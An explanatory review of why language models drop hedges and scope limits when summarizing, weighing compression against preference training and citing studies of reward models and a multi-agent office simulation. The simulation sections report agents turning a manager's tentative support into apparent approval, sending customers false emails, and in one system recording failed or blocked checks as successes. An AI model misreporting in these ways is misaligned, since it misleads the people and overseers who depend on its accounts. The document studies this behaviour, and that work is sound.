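# Do language models drop caveats for lack of room, or because training rewards confident prose?

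## What it means to lose a caveat

Many people now use large language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, to shorten, simplify or reword journal articles, medical records and news stories. These texts often contain caveats, or words that carefully limit a claim, and the caveats tend to disappear when a model does the rewriting. For example, a medical abstract might say, "In a small trial, X may reduce relapse in adults under 40," and a model might summarize this as "X reduces relapse." The summary keeps the drug and the outcome, but a doctor who reads only the summary cannot know that the evidence came from a small trial, that the researchers were unsure, or that the claim covered only adults under 40.

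A caveat is any wording that qualifies a claim's certainty, scope, source or evidence. Losing one can change what people do. A "possible" diagnosis may call for another scan, while a definite one may lead straight to treatment, as Du, Lu and Qu point out in *Possible or Definite?* (2026). In a real case from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a radiology report listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the sentence to say that the disease caused the space. The effects can also spread through a chain of AI agents. At a handoff, where one agent's output becomes another's input, the receiving agent usually gets the finished output without the doubts that shaped it, as *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes.

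### Kinds of caveat

The sentence about X carries three caveats. "May" is a hedge, which lowers the certainty of the claim. "In adults under 40" is a scope limit, which marks where the claim holds. "In a small trial" gives the evidence status, which is the kind and amount of evidence behind the claim. The sentence has no attribution, which would name who makes the claim, as in "According to the manufacturer". The certainty checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), a paper on language models as graders of text, treats several of these separately. It has questions about omitted hedges, claims from a particular study restated as general consensus, and preliminary findings restated as established fact.

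Counting words like "may" and "possibly" only partly captures how certain a sentence sounds, so it is a limited way to measure lost caveats. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) trained annotators to rate how certain each scientific finding sounded, using sentences from news stories and paper abstracts, and compared the ratings with the number of hedge words. The correlation was only 0.55, so the count accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in the ratings. One of their examples, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", contains no hedge word but expresses strong doubt.

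Pei and Jurgens also recorded which aspects of each finding were certain or uncertain: a number, the extent of an effect, a probability, a condition, the researchers' own framing ("we suspect" against "we conclude"), or a suggestion for action. Findings with doubt about a probability or a suggestion were rated much less certain overall, while doubt about a number or an extent made only a small difference. Dropping "approximately" from "approximately 250 participants" therefore probably loses less than dropping "possibly" from "possibly associated with relapse", even though both cuts remove one word.

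Scope limits are harder to spot, because some of them sit in the grammar. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three changes that widen a claim:

- A statement about a counted or limited group becomes a statement about a whole category, as when "75% of patients" becomes "patients". Linguists call the result a generic. It is vague as well as broad, since "children like sweets" could refer to some, most or all children.
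- The past tense becomes the present. "X reduced relapse" reports what happened to the people in a trial, while "X reduces relapse" extends the result to people outside it. The two sentences differ by one letter.
- A description becomes a recommendation, such as "Doctors should offer X." The researchers may have held back from recommending anything because they thought the evidence too weak.

A report can drop some of these kinds of caveat while adding others. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) discusses a paper that found a correlation between fathers talking about weight and adolescents dieting. A popular report changed "fathers" to "parents" and "adolescents" to "kids", and presented the correlation as a cause. It also added the word "could", so it expressed less certainty even though it made a broader, causal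 claim.

That case is a reason to distinguish caveat loss from certainty inflation, which happens when a rewrite expresses a claim with more certainty than its source did. The opposite is certainty deflation. A rewrite can lose a scope limit without inflating certainty, and it can inflate a claim that had no caveat by adding a strengthener, a word such as "definitely" or "proves" that raises expressed certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) uses the term "strengtheners" for such words and "weakeners" for those that lower certainty. In the paper's experiments, some participants relied on a middle group of expressions and others did not.

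### Three ways to lose one

Suppose the abstract about X reports several findings and a model has to summarize it. The claim about relapse could suffer in three ways:

| What the model does | Source | Summary | Caveat loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the whole claim | "X may reduce relapse" | nothing about relapse | No |
| Keeps the claim and deletes the caveat | "X may reduce relapse" | "X reduces relapse" | Yes |
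| Strengthens the verb at the same length | "The trial suggests that X reduces relapse" | "The trial shows that X reduces relapse" | Yes |

Leaving a claim out entirely does not count as losing a caveat, because a reader who finds nothing about relapse has learned nothing false about it. Compression here means producing a shorter text that must omit some of the source's information, so a measure that penalized every missing claim would mostly measure how short the summary was. *InfoLossQA* (2024), a study of simplified texts, similarly instructs annotators to mark information that the simplification omits separately from information that it includes but states so loosely that the original meaning is blurred or lost.

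Writers often put a caveat in a sentence of its own, like the call for further research that Pei and Jurgens quote. If a model leaves that sentence out of a summary but keeps the claim it limited, the omission should count as caveat loss, even though it looks harmless. The test is whether the claim still has its limit somewhere in the summary.

Caveat survival is the share of a source's claims with caveats that keep them in the summary, counting only claims that reach the summary. If a source contains 10 claims with caveats, 6 of them reach the summary, and 2 of those 6 keep their caveat, then caveat survival is 2/6, or about 33%.

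Dividing by 10 instead would give 20%, a figure that mixes two separate facts:

2/10 = 6/10 (claims that reach the summary) × 2/6 (caveat survival)

The mixture can hide a large difference between models. A second model whose summary includes only 3 of the 10 claims, and keeps the hedge on 2 of them, would also score 2/10. But its caveat survival would be 2/3, twice the first model's, and its summary would contain one bare claim instead of four.

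Du and colleagues published the measure closest to this one. They built a test set of 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 pairs of a medical target and an uncertainty cue, such as "pneumonia" and "possible". They check whether each target appears in the model's output and, if it does, whether its level of uncertainty is the same. Their standard is somewhat stricter than caveat survival. They sort cues into five levels, so a change from "probable" to "possible" counts as a failure even though the claim is still hedged.

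A claim with several caveats needs a separate count for each kind of caveat. "X may reduce relapse" keeps the hedge from the original sentence but loses the scope limit and the evidence status, so a single label of "kept" or "lost" would be misleading.

Any such count also depends on the judgments behind it, and people disagree a good deal about how certain a sentence sounds. On agreement scales where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Wührl and colleagues measured 0.20 for certainty, and Belem and colleagues measured about 0.25 when annotators compared pairs of texts. Pei and Jurgens reached 0.67 after giving annotators an hour of training and several rounds of practice and discussion. The scales differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Du and colleagues used fixed rules to extract their pairs so that people wouldn't have to judge every document, but reviewers who checked 891 of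 the pairs found only 82% of them correct. Small differences in how often two models keep caveats probably deserve little weight.

### Fidelity, truth and calibration

A faithful rewrite expresses the same certainty as its source. Belem and colleagues put this as a subtraction. If c(text) is the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

and δ = 0 means that the rewrite preserved the source's certainty. A positive value is inflation and a negative one is deflation. (Most of the models they tested inflated claims more often than they deflated them.)

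This formula does not depend on whether the claim is true. Suppose later large trials show that X does reduce relapse in patients of every age. "X reduces relapse" would still have been an unfaithful summary of a small trial whose researchers wrote "may". And if researchers overstate their result, a faithful summary repeats the overstatement. Peters and Chin-Yee say that they did not assess whether the original papers' claims had enough support, and that they used each paper's wording as the baseline. That seems the right standard for someone who has asked only for a summary, though someone who wants to know whether X works needs more than a faithful summary.

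The model's confidence in its own answers is also a separate matter. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A large literature studies this property, often using the probabilities inside the model. But when a model summarizes a source, its task is to carry over the uncertainty expressed there. A perfectly calibrated model with excellent grounds for confidence in X should still write "may" when it summarizes the small trial.

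The two could be linked if models strengthened the claims they agreed with and weakened the rest. For scientific findings, Belem and colleagues compared how strongly each model supported or opposed a claim with how the claim's certainty changed in the rewrite. They found no meaningful correlation (about −0.1), which makes it less likely that better calibration alone would restore the caveats.

### How an assistant is made

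Developers train a chat assistant in stages, and the model learns something different in each one. This account follows *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages.

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text, mostly from the web. It continues whatever text it receives. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web.

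Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers show the model example answers, and it learns to imitate them, still by predicting one piece of text at a time. The model now answers the same question with "The capital of France is Paris." If the example answers contain hedges, the model learns to hedge in similar places. SFT does not compare better answers with worse ones.

Preference training supplies that comparison. A person, or another model acting as judge, sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. If the request is to summarize an abstract, one answer might keep "may" and "in adults under 40" while the other leaves them out. In the classic method, developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much the judges would like an answer and gives the whole answer a single score. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores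 them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. If the preferred answers tend to have more hedges, or fewer, this training affects the assistant's hedging even when no one has written a rule about it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that trains the assistant on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The assistant still learns from the judges' choices.

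Actual recipes are now much more complex than this outline. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used about 10,000 example answers, comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million example answers and a million preference pairs, then added a stage that rewards answers that can be checked, as in mathematics. By 2026, leading models go through many rounds of training, and some developers merge the skills of several specialist models into one. The companies behind the most complex systems do not publish the full details.

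This makes it harder to attribute lost caveats to a single training stage. The natural test is to compare checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training, but outsiders can do this only when developers release them. Even then, a checkpoint labeled "SFT" (supervised fine-tuning) may have picked up habits that another model learned in preference training. Most of Tülu 3's example answers, for instance, came from other models, including GPT-4o, that had already been through their own later training.

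### The two explanations

The compression explanation is that a summary must leave something out, and models drop caveats because a claim without its caveat is shorter and still looks complete. The preference-training explanation is that judges have favored confident answers over qualified ones, so models trained on their choices leave out caveats even when there is room for them.

Lack of room and training that rewards confident prose can both play a part in dropping the same caveat. A ten-word limit might force a model to cut something from a sentence, and preference training might be why it cuts the word "may".

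## The case that summaries run out of room

The compression explanation rests on three premises:

- A text that is short enough must lose some of its source's information.
- A summarizer drops whatever costs least to lose.
- Caveats cost least to lose.

If all three premises are true, caveats will disappear from summaries even if nobody has ever rewarded a model for sounding confident. A mathematical theory supports the premise about short texts. The claim that dropping caveats loses the least is much harder to support, because it depends on how one measures the loss.

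### What rate-distortion theory proves

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, sketched rate-distortion theory in 1948 and developed it fully in 1959. It describes how rate and distortion are related in compression that loses information, as when a phone shrinks a photograph to a small file. The rate is the amount of information, measured in bits, that the compressed version carries about the original. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The distortion is the average penalty for errors in the compressed version. To calculate it, someone must first supply a distortion measure, a rule d(x, x̂) that sets the penalty for replacing the original x with the version x̂.

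For any average penalty D that the user will accept, the theory gives the lowest possible rate:

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), taken over all ways of compressing for which the average of d(X, X̂) is at most D

Here I(X; X̂) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the compressed version reveals about the original. (Shannon's theorem applies exactly to long runs of messages that share one code, so for a single summary it is an idealization.)

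Hedges make a convenient small case. Suppose half the claims in a set of abstracts have a hedge and half do not, and the penalty is 1 whenever a summary gets a claim's hedge status wrong and 0 otherwise. Then, for D up to 1/2,

R(D) = 1 − h(D), where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

Getting every claim right takes 1 bit per claim. Accepting errors on 11% of claims halves that to 0.5 bits. Accepting errors on 50% reduces it to zero, because a summarizer could write every claim without a hedge, ignoring the source's wording, and still be right half the time.

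But the summarizer could also hedge every claim and be right half the time, so the formula gives no reason to expect certainty inflation rather than deflation. If 80% of the source's claims had hedges, a summarizer with no bits available to record which ones did would do best to hedge everything, and running out of room would make summaries more cautious. Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested leaned toward inflation, so something besides the loss of information must favor leaving hedges out. It could be that omitting a hedge saves a word, or that the distortion measure penalizes an unneeded hedge more than a missing one.

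Shortening a text does not always lose information. "It is possible that X may perhaps reduce relapse" can become "X may reduce relapse", which is five words shorter and expresses about the same doubt. Loss becomes unavoidable only when the summary is too short to hold everything in the source, as a 100-word summary of a 5,000-word paper is. Rate-distortion theory supports the premise that a short enough text must lose information, but it does not determine which information is lost, because the distortion measure is an input to the theory.

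### A seven-word budget

An invented example shows how much the best summary depends on the measure of distortion. A summarizer has to cut "In a small trial, X may reduce relapse in adults under 40" from twelve words to seven. It can only delete whole parts and adjust the verb to fit. Each part has a value, and the distortion is the total value of the deleted parts, so the best summary keeps the most value.

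The example uses two sets of values. Under "topic overlap", a part is valuable if it matches the subject of the source. "May" could appear in an abstract about anything, so it has almost no value. Under "cost of a wrong decision", a part is valuable if a doctor might choose the wrong treatment without it.

| Part | Words | Topic overlap | Cost of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| X reduces relapse (the core claim) | 3 | 10 | 10 |
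| may | 1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| in a small trial | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| in adults under 40 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The core claim takes three words and leaves four. That is enough for any one caveat but never for two, since even the shortest pair needs five words. The candidates are therefore:

| Summary | Words | Topic overlap | Cost of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| X reduces relapse | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| X may reduce relapse | 4 | 10.2 | **16** |
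| In a small trial, X reduces relapse | 7 | 11 | 13 |
| X reduces relapse in adults under 40 | 7 | **12** | 14 |

When summaries are scored by topic overlap, the best one keeps the age group and drops "may". When the source and word limit stay the same but summaries are scored by the consequences of a wrong decision, the best one keeps "may" and drops the age group, even though it is three words under the limit.

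So the premise that losing caveats distorts a summary least is a claim about which distortion measure a language model has learned. A reasonable guess is something like topic overlap. Researchers have long scored summaries by counting the words they share with a human-written summary, and "may" is just one word in that count. But a model could also have learned its measure from preference training, if judges rarely minded a missing hedge. In that case, both lack of room and training would explain the dropped caveats.

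The trade-off in the example also disappears with small changes to the setup. With a limit of eight words, the same summary scores highest on both measures: "X may reduce relapse in adults under 40". Even a measure that gives almost no weight to "may" will keep it when there is a word to spare. Language models can also reword, unlike the summarizer in the example. "X may reduce relapse in under-40s" keeps both the hedge and the age group in six words.

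### How much room a hedge takes

"Cheap to cut" can mean two things. A cut may do little damage under the measure, or it may free a lot of space for the damage it does. One-word hedges do badly on the amount of space:

| Change | Words saved |
|---|---|
| "suggests that" becomes "shows that" | 0 |
| "X reduced relapse" becomes "X reduces relapse" | 0 |
| "X may reduce relapse" becomes "X reduces relapse" | 1 |
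| "75% of patients" becomes "patients" | 2 |
| "in adults under 40" disappears | 4 |
| "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" disappears | 12 |

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has to cut a 200-word abstract to 50 words. The abstract contains five one-word hedges and a 40-word passage on the study's limitations. Deleting every hedge makes about 3% of the 150-word cut, while deleting the limitations passage makes about 27%. A tight word limit is therefore a good explanation for losing the passage but a poor one for losing a "may", and it can't explain changes that save no words.

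A defender of the compression explanation could reply that summaries are limited in how many points they can make, rather than how many words they can use. Someone who asks for three takeaways will get three sentences, whatever their length. This seems a fair description of how people use summaries, and a paragraph on limitations would have to compete for one of the three places. But the reply doesn't explain why summaries drop short hedges, because a word like "may" belongs to a point the summary is already making.

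Most requests for a summary don't set a hard limit. A model asked for "a short summary" sets the length itself and could nearly always have included one more word. If models drop caveats for lack of room, they should drop long ones more often than short ones, and the short ones should return quickly as the limit loosens. If they drop "may" as often as whole sentences about limitations, the cause is probably something else.

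### Lack of room and lack of a slot

A text can also lose a caveat because its format has no place for it. A form with only "approved" and "rejected" boxes cannot record that a manager seems to like the idea, however large the page is. This problem needs a different remedy from a lack of room.

Both problems occur in *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), which simulates an office to study failures between AI agents in a company. A customer wants an 18% discount on a renewal. At a meeting, a finance manager who has looked at the numbers leans toward giving it, but this is only a personal view. The decision belongs to a pricing committee, which was not at the meeting and has received no request.

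Six agents then handle the deal. A deal agent reads the meeting transcript and writes a summary. Other agents enter the deal in the customer database (the CRM record), update the sales forecast and draft an email to the customer. A sales agent decides whether to send the email, and a finance agent handles requests for approval. The sequence runs twice. Only the deal agent sees the transcript, and the others work from what earlier agents wrote.

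Ma and colleagues analyzed 150 runs, which covered ten models under five sets of conditions with three repeats of each. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged every document on several points and had to quote a passage to support each verdict. These are the shares of documents with a misstatement in the first round:

| What the document misstated | Deal summary | CRM record | Forecast | Email draft |
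|---|---|---|---|---|
| How tentative the manager's support was | 137/146 | 78/142 | 79/145 | 51/138 |
| Whether anyone had approved the discount | 3/146 | 43/150 | 38/150 | 33/150 |
| Whether anyone had submitted it for approval | 9/146 | 15/150 | 15/149 | 25/149 |
| Scope | 0/146 | 5/150 | 2/150 | 3/150 |

The deal summaries are the closest thing here to ordinary summaries, and 94% of them dropped the manager's hedge. Nearly all of them still correctly reported that nobody had approved the discount, and none misstated its scope. Lack of room doesn't explain this pattern well. Writing that the manager "personally leans toward" the discount takes two more words than writing that the manager "supports" it, and the summaries included other facts that take at least as many.

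The pattern fits better with a distortion measure that penalizes losing the approval status and scope more than losing the hedge, but it fits equally well with training that has taught models to prefer firm statements. All ten models had already been trained as assistants, so the experiment can't separate these two explanations. The runs also all started from much the same meeting and tested much the same hedge, so the 94% is not a general rate of caveat loss.

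Errors about approval rose from 3 of 146 deal summaries to 43 of 150 CRM records at the next step, and in 41 runs the CRM record was the first document to get the approval status wrong. Its status field has four possible values, and none of them means that one manager likes the idea and the committee hasn't seen it, so an agent that has to fill in the field must pick a false or misleading one. A longer word limit would not add the missing value. The missing value may not be the only cause, though, because the forecast is on a separate branch of the workflow from the CRM record and had nearly as many errors about approval.

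The CRM record is also short of room. Agents can add a note, but the system rejects any note longer than 200 characters, so an agent with more to write has to leave something out. Even so, a caveat can fit. "Finance manager personally inclined to support 18%; pricing committee has not been asked." takes up 89 characters, less than half the limit.

If the missing field were the main problem, adding fields should have reduced the errors. In one of the five conditions, Ma and colleagues gave the CRM record four extra fields. Twelve of the 30 runs in that condition ended with an email that gave the customer a false account of the decision or the request, compared with 9 of 30 in the baseline. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, but there is no sign of an improvement. The agents also consulted the approver less often than in any other condition, in 16 of 30 runs. The researchers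 hypothesize that later agents treat filled-in approval fields as evidence that a review has taken place. A field for recording doubt may be of little use if agents take its presence to mean that the check has been done.

In 50 runs, an agent had to combine a CRM record and a deal summary that contradicted each other. It chose the more committal version in 41 runs and the less committal one in 9, and never pointed out the contradiction. This choice involved neither room nor slots, since the agent had both versions in front of it. When agents were told to prefer the less committal version, false emails fell from 9 of 30 runs to 5 of 30, while the number of emails sent stayed at 21. The agents had no more space than before, though these numbers are small too.

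Across all conditions, the customer received a false email in 38 of the 150 runs. The count ranged from 1 of 15 runs for Grok 4.3 to 9 of 15 for DeepSeek V3.2. An earlier document distorted the facts in 96 runs, but 60 of those ended without a false email, most often because the sales agent corrected the email or held it back.

The problem also appears outside this scenario. Ma and colleagues had a model audit 100 records from seven other agent systems. The model reported 29 failures, and in a recurring kind, the next agent turned an error, doubt or constraint into an established fact. In all seven failures from one system, HyperAgent, a later message or record presented checks as successes when they had failed, been blocked or never finished.

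### What an interface leaves out

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* turns the missing slot into a general argument about interfaces, the formats in which one agent passes work to another. Before an agent acts, it may be torn between several options or almost sure of one. Suppose it has to choose between two search tools. If it favors the first by 51% to 49%, it writes a call to the first tool. If it favors the first by 99% to 1%, it writes exactly the same call. In symbols, two different internal states s₁ and s₂ lead to one output:

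f(s₁) = f(s₂) = a

The agent that receives the call *a* cannot tell whether s₁ or s₂ produced it. A longer call would not help unless the format had a place for the sending agent's doubt. The paper adds that a clean format can mislead, because a complete tool call or a neatly filled field looks as if someone has checked it.

The researchers had Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, answer questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and treated widely scattered answers as a sign of uncertainty. Then they compared how well this uncertainty could be detected from four kinds of handoff: the answer alone, the answer with a score, the answer with a description in words, and a signal from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it produces its text. The hidden states worked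 best. This is modest evidence because it comes from one small model and one set of questions.

The argument also applies only partly to summaries. In the HotpotQA test, the uncertainty is inside the model and may be hard to put into words. The doubt in a medical abstract is already in words, so a free-text summary can keep all of it by repeating "may". The interface argument does seem right for tool calls, scores and status fields.

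If the problem is formats with no place for doubt, agents could write their doubts out in full, but then every later step has to read them, and the text grows at each handoff. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain this in *LProp*, a paper from the same group at Notre Dame. A bare confidence score is shorter, they note, but it omits the alternatives that a later agent would need to revise the answer.

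Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly. If each of n steps adds k words about its doubts, and every later step reads all of them, the total reading is

k × n(n − 1)/2

If each agent in a chain writes 50 words about its doubts and reads those of every agent before it, the agents read 2,250 words about doubts over ten steps and 9,500 over twenty. This is probably the best version of the argument that summaries run out of room. A single "may" costs almost nothing, but explaining reservations at every step of a long chain can become expensive, and a developer who wants to save money will be tempted to trim the explanations.

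Shi and colleagues avoid the growing text by passing numbers instead. Their method keeps a short list of candidate answers, each with a weight and a set of values from the model's hidden states, and adjusts both as new evidence arrives. In tests with two models on four sets of questions, it used on average 61.2% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than AUQ, which stores confidence and explanations in memory, and 71.1% fewer than UProp, which samples many possible courses of action. It also corrected more wrong answers than a version that passed on a 128-token text summary.

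These savings don't measure how much computation written caveats require. Much of AUQ's computation goes to having the model stop and reflect, and UProp's goes to repeated sampling. The new method also needs a model's hidden states, which companies that sell models through a text interface don't usually provide, and another model can't directly use those states.

### Why a later agent cannot restore the caveat

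Losing a hedge early in a chain would matter less if a later agent could put it back. A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits how far this is possible. Let X be the source, Y a summary of it, and Z anything that a later agent writes after seeing only Y. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The later text cannot carry more information about the source than the summary did. The proof takes two lines. The information that Y and Z together carry about X can be split up in two ways:

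I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The term I(X; Z | Y) measures what Z adds about the source X once the summary Y is known. It is zero because Z depends on X only through Y. Therefore I(X; Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z), and since I(X; Y | Z) cannot be negative, I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y).

Suppose again that half of the source's claims have hedges, and that the summary keeps one third of those hedges and adds none. The summary then carries about 0.19 bits of information per claim about whether the source had a hedge, out of a possible 1 bit. A later agent that knows these rates can work out that a claim without a hedge in the summary has a 40% chance of having had one in the source, but it cannot tell which claims did. If it added "may" to all the unhedged claims, it would be wrong for about 60% of them.

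In the office simulation, for example, only the transcript mentions a period of "five business days." If the deal agent leaves it out of the summary, later agents cannot find it.

Another result looks like a counterexample but may not be one. The manager's hedge was missing or wrong in 94% of deal summaries but in only 55% of CRM records and 37% of email drafts, even though the agents that wrote the records and emails never saw the transcript. One likely reason is that nearly all the summaries reported that nobody had approved the discount, so a later agent could infer that the manager's support was tentative. The scoring may also have made the later agents look more accurate. The manager's support was tentative in every run, so an agent that was cautious by default would have been marked correct without having recovered anything about the meeting. Testing whether agents recover the hedge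 would require some meetings in which the manager's support was firm.

The inequality holds only while the later agent depends entirely on the summary. An agent that reopens the source, or asks someone who knows, gets information from outside the chain, but someone still has to use that information to correct the record. In one condition of the simulation, any mention of the discount automatically triggered a query about its approval status. The approver responded in 29 of 30 runs, yet 7 runs still ended with a false email. Ma and colleagues point out that documents written before the reply were not necessarily updated.

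### Compressors without preference training

Programs that shorten text but were not trained on preferences would be a cleaner test than chat assistants. If they drop hedges as often as assistants do at the same length, preference training is not necessary for the loss, although it could still add to it. If they keep most hedges at that length, lack of room alone does not explain the loss in assistants. Three kinds of program could be used for this test, but each has a complication.

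Deletion-based sentence compressors remove words from a sentence and leave the others in order. Many learn from pairs of long and short sentences. If the short sentences in those pairs omit "may", the compressor will tend to drop it too, so a high rate of dropped caveats might reflect how people shorten sentences rather than a lack of room.

Prompt compressors delete tokens from a long prompt so that another model can process it with less computation. A common method scores each token by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that a small language model assigned to the token before seeing it, and deletes the tokens with the lowest scores. In a hypothetical example, if "may" had a probability of 1/8 and "relapse" had a probability of 1/256, their surprisals would be 3 bits and 8 bits, so the compressor would delete "may" first.

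Surprisal is thus an odd distortion measure in practice, because it reflects how easily a model could have guessed a word and ignores what a reader would do without it. Cutting the most predictable words is likely to remove "may" in a field where almost every claim has a hedge, but keep an unusual hedge in a confident text. The test would also be clean only if the small model that supplies the probabilities were a base model.

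Older neural summarizers are the most similar to assistants because they can write new sentences. Many learned only from human-written summaries, though OpenAI was already training summarizers on human preferences in 2020. Older summarizers also often copy long stretches of the source, which preserves hedges whatever the training rewarded. A fair comparison with assistants would match the summaries for length and amount of copying. It would also measure separately how often one-word hedges and long scope limits survive, because a word limit ought to affect the long ones more.

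## The case that training rewards confident prose

Preference training could take "may" out of a summary that has plenty of room for it, but only if four things are true:

1. Judges mark hedged answers down.
2. Reward models learn to do the same.
3. Training passes this preference on to the assistant.
4. The assistant applies it to its reports of other people's claims, as well as to its own answers.

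The evidence is strongest for reward models and patchier for judges and finished assistants. Very little of it concerns summaries, where the doubt being expressed is the source author's rather than the model's.

### How judges treat hedges

*Relying on the Unreliable*, from January 2024, is an early statement of the case. The researchers counted hedges and strengtheners in four collections of preference data, including OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that judges chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. For strengtheners, the figures were 2.72% and 2.95%. The judges therefore slightly preferred plain statements to both hedges and strengtheners.

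These gaps are small. Every comparison has one chosen text and one rejected text, so a rate of 50% would show no preference, and about 47% of the texts with hedges were chosen. The counts also don't show that the hedge was the reason for the choice. When the same researchers gave nine models multiple-choice exam questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time. A judge who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject hedged answers more often.

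*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides a better test by changing the tone on purpose. The study gave models hidden instructions to use an assertive or a cautious tone when writing news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Separate groups of paid raters scored the quality of each text, marked its errors and rated its assertiveness. Quality and assertiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.68, and the cautious texts got the lowest quality scores.

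This experiment probably exaggerates the penalty for an ordinary hedge. The instruction was to write in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" tone, as if the model did not know the topic, which is much stronger than a well-placed "may". It also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Refusals lowered quality scores more than any other error in the paper's main analysis, so some of the penalty for caution was a penalty for not doing the task.

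Hosking and colleagues checked some of the texts themselves and found that raters missed many factual errors and many places where a text misrepresented what was in the request. Raters missed more of both in assertive texts. A request to summarize an article includes the article, so judges are probably less likely to notice distortions of it in a confident summary. The results pool summaries with two other tasks, so the size of the effect for summaries alone is unclear. Judges who don't dislike caveats could therefore still reward the loss of one, because they like the smoother sentence and don't notice what is missing.

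Many judges are now language models with written instructions, which can include giving credit for expressing doubt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes an efficient way to generate preference data, includes instructions for scoring whether an answer's confidence fits its correctness. This should protect some hedges, but it compares the answer with the truth, while a summary has to match its source. A judge that treated X as effective could give "X reduces relapse" full marks for being correct and confident, even if the source described a small trial and used the word "may".

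DeVilling (2025) makes a much stronger claim about human judges in *The Polite Liar*, a philosophical essay arguing that preference training makes models indifferent to truth. The essay says that raters "consistently prefer" assertive text to hedged text and credits this to OpenAI's 2020 paper *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, but gives no figure or passage from that paper. It also cites a comparison in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians' for quality and empathy, but that finding concerns overall presentation and doesn't isolate hedges. The counts in preference data suggest a slight lean toward assertive text, so "consistently" looks too strong. DeVilling acknowledges that the essay is conceptual and introduces no new benchmarks, and it is better read as a statement of the hypothesis than as evidence for it.

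### What reward models learn

A reward model has to turn choices between answers into a score for each answer. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to request x, the probability that a judge picks answer A over answer B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives high probabilities to the choices judges made.

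The formula for training a reward model doesn't include judges' reasons for their choices. If hedged answers lose more often because they are more often wrong, scoring hedges lower still improves the model's predictions of those choices, at least when the model can't detect which answers are wrong. A reward model could therefore learn to penalize "may" even if the judges meant to penalize only errors.

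*Relying on the Unreliable* tested this on a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project that had trained it on the same four collections of preference data. The researchers asked for the capitals of countries and phrased the responses in 30 ways. They compared the scores with how often people in a separate experiment had relied on answers phrased in each style:

| Style of answer | Average reward | How often people relied on it |
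|---|---|---|
| Plain ("It's...") | 4.03 | 86% |
| With a strengthener ("I'm sure it's...") | 0.82 | 89% |
| With a hedge ("I'm not sure, maybe it's...") | −1.86 | 10% |

People treated plain answers as nearly the same as emphatic ones. A missing hedge matters partly because readers take it as a sign of certainty. The reward model scored plain answers well above emphatic ones, and hedged answers far below both.

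The reward gap between plain and hedged answers is 5.89, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means the plain answer should win 99.7% of the time. Yet in the preference data, judges chose about 47% of the texts that had hedges. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a hedge makes up much more of a short answer like "maybe it's Nouakchott" than of a long text. Still, the contrast suggests that a reward model can learn a heavy penalty for hedging from judges' slight preference against it.

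Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias with numbers in place of words. They added a random confidence score to each of two copies of the same answer, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models they tested consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether judges had originally chosen or rejected the answer. Leng and colleagues note that preference data rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the reward models had probably generalized from other signs of confidence.

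The most current measurements come from Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*. They used questions from four benchmarks, which covered school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and reasoning. For each question they compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". A good reward model, they argue, should rank the answers in this order:

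plain and right ≥ hedged and right ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ plain and wrong

They tested five reward models. Three came from the developer Skywork, including the one that led the public RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. Another came from the Allen Institute for AI, and the last was the OpenAssistant model from the 2024 study.

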